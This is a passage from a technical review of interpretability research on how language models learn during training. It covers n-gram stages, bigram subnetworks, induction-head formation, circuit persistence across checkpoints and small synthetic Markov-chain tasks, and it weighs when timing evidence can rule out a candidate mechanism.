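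All the models went through the stages in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. Models trained on the second collection generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens. Researchers who have no checkpoints for the model they are studying can therefore infer the order from other models, but not the step numbers.

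Michaelov and colleagues point out that their Mamba and RWKV models had under 170 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The designs might diverge later in training or at larger sizes. The correlation of 0.93 also calls for some caution, because any reasonable model gives "the" more probability than "giraffe", which raises correlations, and 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variance unshared.

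### What a shared order can distinguish

Suppose a model has to continue a text in which an unusual name appears for the second time. It could find the first occurrence and copy the word that came next, or it could keep a running summary of which words have followed which names and consult that. The first method suits a transformer's architecture, and the second suits RWKV's. But a transformer could also build up a summary as it reads, so both mechanisms are candidates for a transformer.

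The order in which the model learned n-grams barely helps to choose between the two mechanisms. Networks that can look back and networks that have to summarise go through the same stages, so the observed order is about equally probable under either mechanism and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same applies to any pair of mechanisms that differ only in the way these architectures differ. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure something that would differ between them, such as how soon copying appears after the bigram stage.

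A regular order makes some mechanisms improbable. The 1,418 checkpoints come from about 80 training runs, and every run showed the same progression. If 4% of such runs followed a different order, the chance of seeing none in 80 would be only about 4%, assuming the runs are independent. Many of them differ only in their random seed, so the true uncertainty is larger. A mechanism that required a model to learn 5-grams before word frequencies is still unlikely, but few researchers would propose one.

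### Individual tokens and a second language

More recent work has followed models that learned from both Chinese and English, although it measures something slightly different. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. For their main analysis of training over time, they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. Rather than comparing predictions with n-gram predictors, they followed the loss on individual tokens in particular passages. For a typical token it stays level, drops over a fairly short period and levels off again, which they describe with an S-shaped curve:

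$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t - \tau_i))\big]$$

In this equation, $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop for token $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the drop's sharpness, and $\tau_i$, the token's learning time, is the step at the centre of the drop. Tokens that can be predicted from a short context tended to have earlier learning times, as expected from the n-gram results. The drop for a given token also came at much the same point in runs with different random seeds.

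The smooth average loss is therefore the sum of many separate events spread over the whole of training. Three-word patterns start to matter at a separate step for each token that depends on one, rather than at a single step for all tokens. A researcher who needs to know when a model learned a statistic for an exclusion argument should measure this on the tokens that the behaviour involves, because an average over ordinary text could give a time that is too early or too late for those tokens by a large factor.

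### N-gram-like output and n-gram components

A checkpoint whose predictions are close to those of a bigram predictor doesn't necessarily contain a component that stores bigram frequencies. For any model that uses only the current word, the bigram probabilities are the predictions with the lowest possible loss, so training pushes such a model's outputs towards them regardless of which parts produce those outputs.

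For example, a network might represent "hot" as an adjective that goes with food and drink, and raise the probability of all food and drink words after it. Its output could be nearly the same as a bigram table's on common pairs such as "hot water", but would differ on rare pairs, because the network would give "hot cider" a reasonable probability even if that pair never occurred in its training data. Rare pairs contribute little to an average over ordinary text, so the usual curves would hardly distinguish the two mechanisms, but a test of only rare and unseen pairs could.

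Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely simple statistical rules match the predictions of trained models. The rules extend ordinary n-grams by allowing words in the context to be skipped or replaced. Given "the tired dog", a rule can use counts of what followed all three words in the training data, drop "tired" and use counts for "the dog", or let any word stand in place of "tired". With up to seven tokens of context, this gives 378 distinct rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule and the model ranked the same token first for up to 79% of predictions in a model trained on children's stories and 68% in a model trained on Wikipedia. The children's stories model agreed with the chosen rule more often than it predicted the actual next token, which it did 69.6% of the time.

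Nguyen, however, chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. When he fixed one rule in advance, which used the longest context found in the training data up to seven tokens, agreement on the stories was 56.7%. The additional agreement comes from having hundreds of rules to choose from for every token. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they don't predict which rule will fit a new context. A mechanism would have to include whatever selects the rule, and that selection may be the harder part of the computation.

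His results during training agree with the n-gram curves. The distance between the model and the best rule with up to four tokens of context shrank and later grew, while the distance to rules with six or seven tokens kept shrinking. In a larger model that he deliberately trained for too long, predictions from the last few tokens alone eventually got worse, even on text it had trained on. He takes this to mean that the model was using capacity to memorise long passages at the expense of short patterns.

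Nguyen also found that predictions varying little between five training runs tended to be close to those of one of the simpler rules, which used only the most recent tokens. This was true even for some sequences that were rare in the training data. The finding may help researchers decide where to look for a simple mechanism, since a prediction that changes from run to run can't follow one fixed rule in all of them.

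Showing that a network has an n-gram component requires evidence from inside it, and researchers have searched Pythia models for small subnetworks that produce bigram predictions. A less direct approach is to test what information the residual stream contains and whether the loss depends on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained probes to read 12 properties of the text from the stream, including a token's unigram, bigram and trigram probabilities. They measured how much of the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the stream lay along the directions that each probe used. In a stream of 1,000 numbers, a random direction accounts for 0.1% of that sensitivity on average. The score is the base-2 logarithm of a direction's share divided by this random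 share, so a direction that accounts for 0.8% scores 3. For the final measure, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random labels.

The sensitivity measure began to rise at step 16 for unigram and bigram probabilities, but stayed near zero through step 32 for most other properties. It usually reached its first peak before the probe's fastest improvement, in 11 of the 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. It also changed before the models' outputs shifted relative to the n-gram predictors. Curves based on outputs may therefore date these statistics somewhat late, which can lead to wrongly excluding a mechanism. The sensitivity measure is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information. But it identifies directions in the residual stream, which every earlier component may have contributed to, so it doesn't show which component computed the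 bigram probability or whether any single one did.

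## Components located at successive checkpoints

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) tested whether language models contain a part that works like a bigram table. They searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for a bigram subnetwork, a small set of weights that still gives bigram predictions when every other weight in the layers is zero. They repeated the search at many checkpoints to follow the subnetwork through pretraining.

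### Bigram subnetworks

The search leaves the model's weights frozen and learns a mask, which has one switch per weight. In place of a weight $\theta_i$, the masked network uses

$$\theta_i \times \sigma(m_i / T)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the switch's setting $m_i$ into a number between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ falls slightly at every step, which pushes each switch towards fully on or fully off. A setting of 0.5 lets through 62% of the weight when $T$ is 1 and over 99% when $T$ is 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts only the settings, to minimise

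$$\text{CrossEntropy}(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \times (\text{average switch value})$$

The first term is small when the masked network's predictions are close to a bigram predictor's, and the second adds a penalty for every weight the mask keeps. The search never switches off the embeddings or the matrix that turns the network's final vectors into next-token probabilities.

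Chang and Bergen judged each subnetwork by how well its surprisals correlated with the bigram predictor's. A surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the token that actually came next. In every model, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the correlation levelled off once the mask kept roughly 10 million weights. Much smaller subnetworks also had high correlations. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings had a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the whole model.

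When Chang and Bergen removed these few weights from the full model, its loss rose steeply and it generated a single common token over and over. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

The bigram subnetwork had more of its weights in the first MLP than in any other block. Chang and Bergen fitted one linear map from each layer's activations to the current token's embedding and another to the model's final activations, then measured how much rotation each map involved. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the rotation to the current token's embedding from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final activations from 70.5 to 46 degrees. This suggests that the first layer does much of the conversion from representing the current token to predicting the next one. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this conversion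 much better than random subnetworks did.

A component can keep developing after its characteristic output has become less apparent. Pythia 1B's predictions came closest to a bigram predictor's early in training and then moved away, but its bigram subnetwork kept improving for more than 2,000 further steps and was at its best near step 4,000. Researchers who dated the subnetwork from the model's output alone would therefore place its peak too early. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights were enough for a correlation of 0.949 near step 4,000, but the same number gave only 0.919 by the end of training, at step 143,000. They suggest that the model had partly reused these weights for subtler predictions.

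### The same search in an untrained network

Chang and Bergen also ran the search at step 0, when every weight was still random, and again found the subnetwork concentrated in the first MLP, so training can't have produced that concentration. They suggest it comes from the architecture combined with the task of predicting the next token, perhaps because gradients are larger in the early layers.

With no penalty on the number of weights, the search reached a correlation of 0.896 in an untrained Pythia 1B, compared with 0.987 in the trained one. When Chang and Bergen gave the untrained model the trained model's embeddings and output matrix, the correlation rose to 0.986. Those trained parts reached only 0.628 when the mask removed everything else. The layers connecting them were therefore also needed, but their weights could be random as long as the search could select which ones to keep.

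Like Chen and colleagues' searches for circuits in GPT-2, a search over 805 million switches may assemble something that the intact model doesn't use. This problem also affects comparisons between checkpoints. Each search used its own checkpoint's embeddings, so the improvement up to step 4,000 could come from better embeddings as much as from a component forming in the first MLP. This objection is limited because a search with no penalty for keeping weights keeps about half of them, and doing the same job with 0.17% is much harder. Chang and Bergen also report lower correlations at step 0 than later in training.

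The best evidence that the search finds a real subnetwork is its overlap with a second mask, trained to preserve the model's own predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, this second mask kept 0.93% of the weights, including 38% of the bigram subnetwork. That is 15 times the overlap expected by chance, even after accounting for both masks being concentrated in the same blocks. Together with the effect of removing the subnetwork, this shows that the model relies on these weights.

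The result doesn't show that the model relies on these weights for bigram predictions in particular. A model that had lost only its knowledge of word pairs should still be able to use wider context, so its text should be poor but varied. Repeating one token looks more like the result of damage to an early stage that all later computation needs. Chang and Bergen don't claim that trained models make bigram predictions internally, and they note that other weights might be able to serve the same function.

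### Stages in a two-layer model

The proposal to explain networks through the transitions in their training led to a detailed study of one small language model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an attention-only transformer with two layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how many independent ways of changing the weights would raise the loss.

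To define it, take all the settings near the current weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is just $w_1^2$ and the second weight does nothing, they fill a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. An unused weight therefore lowers the coefficient by 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it at each checkpoint by letting the weights wander randomly nearby and measuring how much the loss rose. They put a boundary between stages wherever the curve was briefly level, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and components within each stage.

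By about step 900, the model's predictions were close to a bigram predictor's. Its average cross-entropy with the bigram frequencies was 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) above the lowest possible value. It had learned, for example, that "des" often precedes "ire". This model had no MLPs, so a near-bigram stage doesn't require the first-MLP subnetwork of the larger models, and at least two mechanisms can produce the same stage in the learning order.

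From step 900 to step 6,500, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "honorable" and "database". Next it developed an induction circuit, which takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Dursley" twice, split into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the first "ley", a previous-token head in layer 1 records that the token before it was "urs". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head in layer 2 uses that record to attend to the first "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. The previous-token heads strengthened from step 6,500 onwards and the induction heads from step 8,500 to step 17,000. Over the same period, the model became much better at predicting tokens late in a text than tokens early in it.

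Complexity sometimes fell during training. The coefficient dropped while the previous-token heads were forming, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know why. A second transformer learned to predict numbers from example pairs in its input. It first predicted without using the examples, then learned to use them. Later its coefficient also fell, as many of its weights shrank to zero and it got worse at handling unusually large inputs. The saddle-to-saddle theory of learning in steps describes only increases in complexity, so it doesn't account for these decreases.

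Five runs with different random seeds all went through the first four stages, as judged by the coefficient. But the measurements of heads and n-grams come from one run, and even five runs are too few to show that a different order is rare.

### A sound exclusion

An exclusion argument works for the first of these stages. It shows that, at step 900, the model's near-bigram predictions didn't depend on any component that requires information about word positions in the text.

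Hoogland and colleagues tested when the model begins to rely on its positional embeddings, the learned vectors that give it explicit information about each place in the text. At each checkpoint, they set these vectors to zero and measured the loss at 13 places, from the 1st token to the 1,000th. Until about step 900, removing the embeddings barely changed the loss at any of these places. After that, it noticeably increased the loss.

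The design of the network shows why a previous-token head is among the excluded components. Without positional vectors, the weight that a first-layer head at token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s(x_i,\,x_j)}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s(x_i,\,x_k)}}$$

where the score $s$ depends only on which two tokens they are. Shuffling the earlier tokens changes the order of the terms but not their sum. At "dog", the head therefore gives exactly the same output for "the old dog" as for "old the dog", and it can't pick out the previous token. The induction circuit in this model starts with first-layer heads that do just that, so it couldn't have produced the predictions at step 900.

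The argument does not rule out all use of word order. A second-layer head could recover some order even without positional vectors, because the first-layer output at each token depends only on that token and those before it. The test also measured average loss, so the positional embedding could have affected a few rare tokens without noticeably changing the result. One premise follows from the architecture and an intervention on the same checkpoint supports the other, so the argument does not rely on a general theory of what networks learn first.

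That is also why the exclusion doesn't carry over to the finished network. It applies to the weights at step 900, and training changed those weights for tens of thousands of steps afterwards. To conclude that the finished model predicts "ire" after "des" without using position, researchers would have to assume that the mechanism persisted. There is reason to doubt this in this model, because the finished model's induction heads also raise the probability of "ire" if "desire" has already appeared in the text. The prediction could come from the stored word pair, from copying, or from both, and the test at step 900 can't show how much each contributes.

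Researchers could separate them in the finished model by stopping the previous-token heads from passing on their records and checking whether "ire" remains likely after "des". Setting the positional embedding to zero again would be a poor substitute. The whole model depends on it by then, so a drop in performance might reflect general damage, like the drop Yavuz caused by zeroing neurons with nearly constant activations.

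The same run also shows that it can be hard to tell when a component formed, even with full access. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later made up the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, but Hoogland and colleagues found no sign of this in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The circuit therefore formed thousands of steps earlier if judged by its wiring than if judged by its function. An exclusion argument depends on the later date, because wiring that doesn't yet affect the output can't explain a behaviour. The earlier date matters for claims that the circuit couldn't have started to form by then.

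### Induction heads in larger models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly early in training, during what *Position* calls a phase transition. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of every size. Olsson's group also compared finished models of different depths. According to Hoogland and colleagues' summary, models with no attention layers learned bigrams, and models with one layer learned skip-trigrams, which are three-token patterns with a gap in them. The order of stages within one training run therefore resembles the order in which abilities appear as models get deeper.

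A model's depth is a firmer basis for ruling out a mechanism than its training history. A model with no attention layers receives no information about earlier tokens, so it can't contain an induction head however long it trains. But if a deeper model behaves like a shallow one early in training, its design still allows it to develop the missing component later.

The timing of this transition also supports, but doesn't prove, Belrose and colleagues' hypothesis that the Pythia models learned to work out the statistics of artificial text while reading it. The models' loss on such text began its second fall at about step 1,024. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, this was after 2.1 billion tokens, just as induction heads start to form. An induction head would help with bigram text because it uses what followed the current word earlier in the same text. However, the timing doesn't explain why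 the improvement within bigram text became visible so much later.

### Circuits that change their heads

Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence that a mechanism can persist. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout the models' 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

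The heads needed for a task appeared after about the same number of tokens in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while the models were improving at the task or just before. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the improvement. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage and only three fall in that window, so the timing is too coarse to rule out that another mechanism briefly came first.

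Heads continued to change function after the circuits had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function near the end of training while another head took it up. Performance stayed stable through such changes.

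Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model does the Mary-and-John task and found three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In the larger models, heads that respond to duplicate tokens also take part.
2. Another group of heads, the S-inhibition heads, pass this information on, which steers the name movers away from "John".
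3. The name movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

The researchers calculated a ratio for each step. For example, to measure how much the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, they disrupted the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, then divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disrupting everything that feeds into the name movers. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the ratio for the last step was above 70%. In all the models tested from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios stayed stable from when the circuit formed to the end of training, and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed function.

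This supports the premise that mechanisms persist, provided a mechanism is defined by the jobs its heads do rather than by which heads do them. However, Tigges and colleagues derived the ratios from the finished model's algorithm and applied them only to checkpoints where every type of head was already present. They could therefore show that this algorithm persisted once it existed, but couldn't identify what came before it. A ratio just above 50% also leaves room for other components to contribute substantially, and those could have changed without affecting the result much.

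Heads of the same type can also play different roles in different models. In GPT-2, copy-suppression heads made the Mary-and-John answer worse by lowering the probability of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they improved it by lowering the probability of the wrong one. Anyone using the time when such heads formed to rule out a mechanism would therefore need to establish what the heads do in that particular model.

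Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing in models of different sizes as support for the idea that networks learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so these frequencies were the same, but we also can't tell from the result whether the timing would hold for other data. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, which could be less stable.

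### Features followed with crosscoders

Attention heads are large components, so finer details may change even when the algorithm at that level is stable. Researchers usually extract finer features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Dictionaries learned separately at different checkpoints don't correspond to each other, so it is hard to tell whether a feature has persisted. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once.

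Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to pretraining. If $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$ for some token, the crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_c$$

The first equation combines all the checkpoints' activations into one list of feature strengths $f$. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that list, using weights specific to that checkpoint. Training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty for active features with large rebuilding weights. If a feature doesn't help rebuild one checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its weights for that checkpoint towards zero. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes using crosscoders in the same way on models that learn one task after another, to show which features survive each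 new task.

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting the behaviour being studied. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and divided each checkpoint's effect by the total over all the checkpoints compared. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". In Pythia 1B, accuracy on this task rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, and stayed level until 286 billion.

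The features behind that accuracy changed during training. After 1 billion tokens, many of the important ones responded to particular word pieces, such as "-ans" or "-ists". After 4 billion, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people. By 286 billion, there were detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. OLMo 1B, a model from another family, showed a similar trend over a longer period.

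Of the preposition detector's total effect on agreement over the three checkpoints, 99% came at 286 billion tokens and only 1% at 4 billion, when the model was already over 90% accurate. According to these estimates, the model learned agreement without appreciable help from the detector and began using it later, with no change in accuracy to reveal this. It can therefore be a mistake to exclude a component from the finished model's mechanism because the behaviour appeared first.

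Features can also lose importance and regain it. A detector for the word "woman" had 55% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. Such cases were uncommon, but they mean that finding a feature nearly absent at one checkpoint is weak evidence that it will be absent later.

These results are consistent with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found. They tested stability only on the Mary-and-John task, and an algorithm described as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb form" could stay the same while the features that carry out its first step are replaced one by one. Whether a mechanism persists therefore depends on how finely researchers describe it. If two candidate mechanisms differ only in their features, researchers need evidence that the features persist, and evidence about heads is not enough.

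Bayazit and colleagues approximated the features' effects from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn, and they acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They studied one middle layer and relied on people to judge what each feature responds to. With only three checkpoints in a comparison, a feature that first appears at 4 billion tokens could have formed at any point between 1 billion and 4 billion. Features from very early checkpoints were also harder to interpret, which matters because exclusion arguments often depend on what was absent early in training.

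Other studies report more concentrated changes. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders and found clear thresholds in training at which features for particular subjects emerged. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features with crosscoders and found that most began to form around one specific point and that more complex patterns emerged later. They connect this to two phases of training, in which a model first learns statistics and then features.

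If most features start to form at about the same time, their order is little help in distinguishing mechanisms built from them. The order could still be evidence against a mechanism that relies on one of the late, complex features to explain an early behaviour. Even then, the argument would apply only to the model at the time the behaviour appeared, and the preposition detector shows how much can change after that.

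## Small tasks with known candidate mechanisms

In small artificial tasks, researchers can check whether an exclusion argument gives the right answer. They write the rule that generates the data, work out which solutions a small network could learn, and examine its weights and attention patterns to find out which one it did learn. Nobody can make this check on a pretrained language model, because there is no independent way to find out which mechanism it contains.

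### Unigrams and bigrams in context

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so memorising which token usually follows which did not help, and the network had to infer this from each sequence.

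Suppose the only tokens are a and b, and the sequence so far is "a b a b b a b a". The unigram solution counts tokens. There are four of each, so it gives b a probability of about 1/2. The bigram solution looks only at what followed each earlier a, which was b all three times. Its best estimate that token $j$ comes after token $i$ is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of different tokens. Here that gives b a probability of 4/5.

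A transformer with two attention layers can compute this with an induction circuit, in which the second layer attends to every token whose recorded predecessor is the current token.

The networks learned in stages. Their predictions were uniform at first, then the loss dropped quickly to the level of the unigram solution and stayed near it for a long time. A second quick drop brought the loss close to the best possible value. Divergence measurements showed that the predictions also matched the unigram solution on the plateau and the bigram solution afterwards. In a one-layer network, the second drop never happened. When each token depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through uniform, unigram, bigram and then trigram stages.

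This task tests the exclusion argument. The network predicts better than chance from the first drop onwards, but at that stage its predictions still ignore which token follows which, so the induction circuit can't be responsible for them. The same conclusion would be wrong for the finished network, because its attention patterns are those of the induction circuit. The mechanism changed during training, and predicting better than chance is too broad a behaviour to reveal the change. The narrower behaviour of predicting what usually follows the current token first appears at the second drop, and its timing gives no reason to exclude the circuit.

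The unigram stage also turned out to be unnecessary. Edelman and colleagues trained networks on other chains, including some in which token frequencies didn't help with prediction. Those networks learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. So the unigram solution may delay the bigram one, and an induction circuit can form in this task without token frequencies first influencing the predictions.

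Changing the chains can also change how well one token predicts the next, which weakens the comparison. In two-token chains with independent, uniformly random probabilities, the squared correlation between neighbouring tokens averages 1/6. If both tokens must be equally common in the long run and the chance of a repeat is uniformly random, the average is 1/3. Some of the extra speed could therefore come from a stronger bigram signal.

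To explain the plateau, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two adjustable parts. A list of weights sets how far back the first layer attends, and a table sets how strongly the second layer attends to each recorded token, given the current one. From a uniform start with two tokens, the first training step raises the table's entries for matching tokens about four times as much as the others, which is the right direction. But it also shifts the first layer's attention towards the current position instead of the previous one. Because the table is still nearly uniform, this produces the unigram solution. The weight for looking back one token becomes the largest only at the second step, after the table's entries for matching tokens have grown larger than the rest. The second layer therefore learns before the first, although the evidence for this was less clear in full transformers.

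On the way to the bigram solution, the first layer also learned to look back three tokens, five tokens and so on, which the finished solution doesn't need. A rough calculation for two-token chains explains this. If neighbouring tokens have correlation $\rho$, tokens $d$ places apart have correlation $\rho^d$, and the benefit of looking back $d$ places is roughly the average of $\rho^{d+1}$ over all chains. This average is 1/6 for $d = 1$ and 1/15 for $d = 3$, but zero for $d = 2$ because $\rho$ is negative as often as positive. Looking back three places is somewhat useful until the network has learned to look back one. Full transformers showed the same pattern shortly before the second drop. A component can therefore grow because it helps temporarily, even if the final mechanism doesn't use it.

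The simplified analysis covers only the first steps of training. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to n-grams of any length and vocabularies of any size. It finds that solutions that use too few preceding tokens are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero. Like the saddle points in theories of stepwise learning, they can stall training for a long time, but not every network has to go through them.

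Proof that a transformer can implement a solution is also only weak evidence that it will learn it, although proof that it can't does rule the solution out. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from random n-gram models, which transformers had already been proved able to represent exactly. For 6-grams over eight symbols with arbitrary probabilities, the transformers' divergence from the true model was about 67, compared with 3 for classic counting methods. The transformers did far better when similar contexts had similar continuations.

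### An induction circuit that forms backwards

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which knowledge from outside the sequence also helps. The sequences follow the character-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays, except that each sequence has a few trigger characters, and each trigger is always followed by a character chosen at random for that sequence. If "q" is a trigger and "m" comes after it once, "m" comes after every later "q" too, but in the next sequence it might be "x". Two-layer transformers predicted the characters after repeated triggers with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55%.

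To follow each part of the mechanism, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network until it had only four matrices to learn. One stores the general character pairs. The other three make up the induction circuit, and they learn in the reverse of the order in which they act:

| Matrix | Job | Acts | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | Finds the previous character | First | Last |
| Second-layer attention | Finds characters that followed earlier copies of the current one | Second | Second |
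| Second-layer output | Turns the character it finds into a prediction | Last | First |

The general character pairs came before the complete circuit, as bigrams come before induction heads in language models.

The evidence for the order within the circuit comes from freezing parts of it for the first 300 steps. With the output matrix frozen, the attention matrices learned nothing. With both attention matrices frozen at their random starting values, the output matrix still learned the right associations, although the network's predictions remained poor. Of the two attention matrices, the second layer's was easier to train without the other, but training them together worked best.

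The gradient explains this. For a matrix that receives an input $x$ and contributes to the prediction, one small step of gradient descent adds an amount proportional to

$$\sum_k P(k)\; u_k\,(\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^\top$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector that raises the probability of character $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average input when $k$ comes next, and $\hat\mu_k$ is the average input weighted by the probability the network currently assigns to $k$. The step therefore links $k$ to whatever is unusually common in the input before $k$.

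At the start, attention is spread evenly, so the output matrix receives a blend of all the characters so far. If "m" is the right answer after a repeated trigger, the blend must already contain "m", while other characters are no more common than usual. The output matrix can therefore learn to turn "m" in its input into a prediction of "m" before the network has learned where to attend. Until the output matrix learns this, a shift of attention changes only a random output. Afterwards, attending to the right place improves the prediction, which gives the attention matrices a useful training signal. Bietti and colleagues proved for a simplified case that three gradient steps, one on each matrix in this order, are enough to build the circuit.

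Freezing shows directly that one part of this network can't learn until another has, unlike in the chain of two weights that multiply an input of 1, where neither weight had to come first. An exclusion argument based on this dependency would be sound for this network, because no working induction circuit exists if the output matrix hasn't learned its associations.

However, the length of the wait depends on the data. The model learned the in-context rule more slowly when triggers were few or rare, probably because the output matrix had fewer examples to learn from. Triggers that varied between sequences seemed to slow the attention matrices instead. The previous-character head also learned early positions in a sequence much faster than late ones, so when it appears to form depends on which positions a researcher tests. Late in training, the measured associations in the output matrix and the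 general-pair matrix got slightly worse. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the way these two matrices share the computation had started to change, which their tests weren't designed to detect.

### Four tokens at once

Rende and colleagues found the same backward order in a task with more layers. Before making their clones of text, they generated artificial sequences of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of ten, in which tokens interact only in groups of four. They trained their simplified transformers to predict a hidden token. The number of layers in these transformers limits how many tokens can interact, and three layers are enough for groups of four.

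Every interaction in these data involves four tokens, but pairs of tokens are also correlated, so a network can make some progress with pairs alone. To find out how much, Rende and colleagues trained separate models that could use only pairs or only triples and recorded the lowest loss each reached. The one-layer network's loss levelled off at the pairs-only value, and the two-layer network's at the triples-only value. The three-layer network's loss levelled off temporarily at both values before the network captured the full four-token interaction.

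They also measured how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values. In the three-layer network, only the last layer moved in the early epochs, as the loss reached the limit for pairs. The middle layer moved next, and together the two layers captured triples. The first layer barely changed until near the end of training.

A smaller version of the network shows why. Let the tokens be ordinary numbers, with $x_0$ hidden and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ visible. With two layers, the prediction is

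$$y = \sum_j a_j\,(x_j + \lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j = \sum_k B_{jk}\,x_k$$

The $a_j$ are the last layer's weights and the $B_{jk}$ are the first layer's. The plain $x_j$ reaches the last layer through a skip connection, which carries the input past the first layer unchanged, as the residual stream does in an ordinary transformer. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - y)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

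$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_0 - y)(x_j + \lambda_j^2)\big], \qquad \frac{dB_{jk}}{dt} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_0 - y)\,a_j\,\lambda_j\,x_k\big]$$

When all the weights are zero, so are $y$ and every $\lambda_j$. The last layer's rate is then $\mathbb{E}[x_0 x_j]$, the correlation between the hidden token and a visible one. The first layer's rate is zero because it has both $a_j$ and $\lambda_j$ as factors, so only the last layer receives a gradient. Real training starts from small random weights, but the last layer's rate is still much larger. If all the weights are around 0.01, the first layer's rate has a factor of about 0.0001, the product of two such numbers, while the last layer's rate has no small factor.

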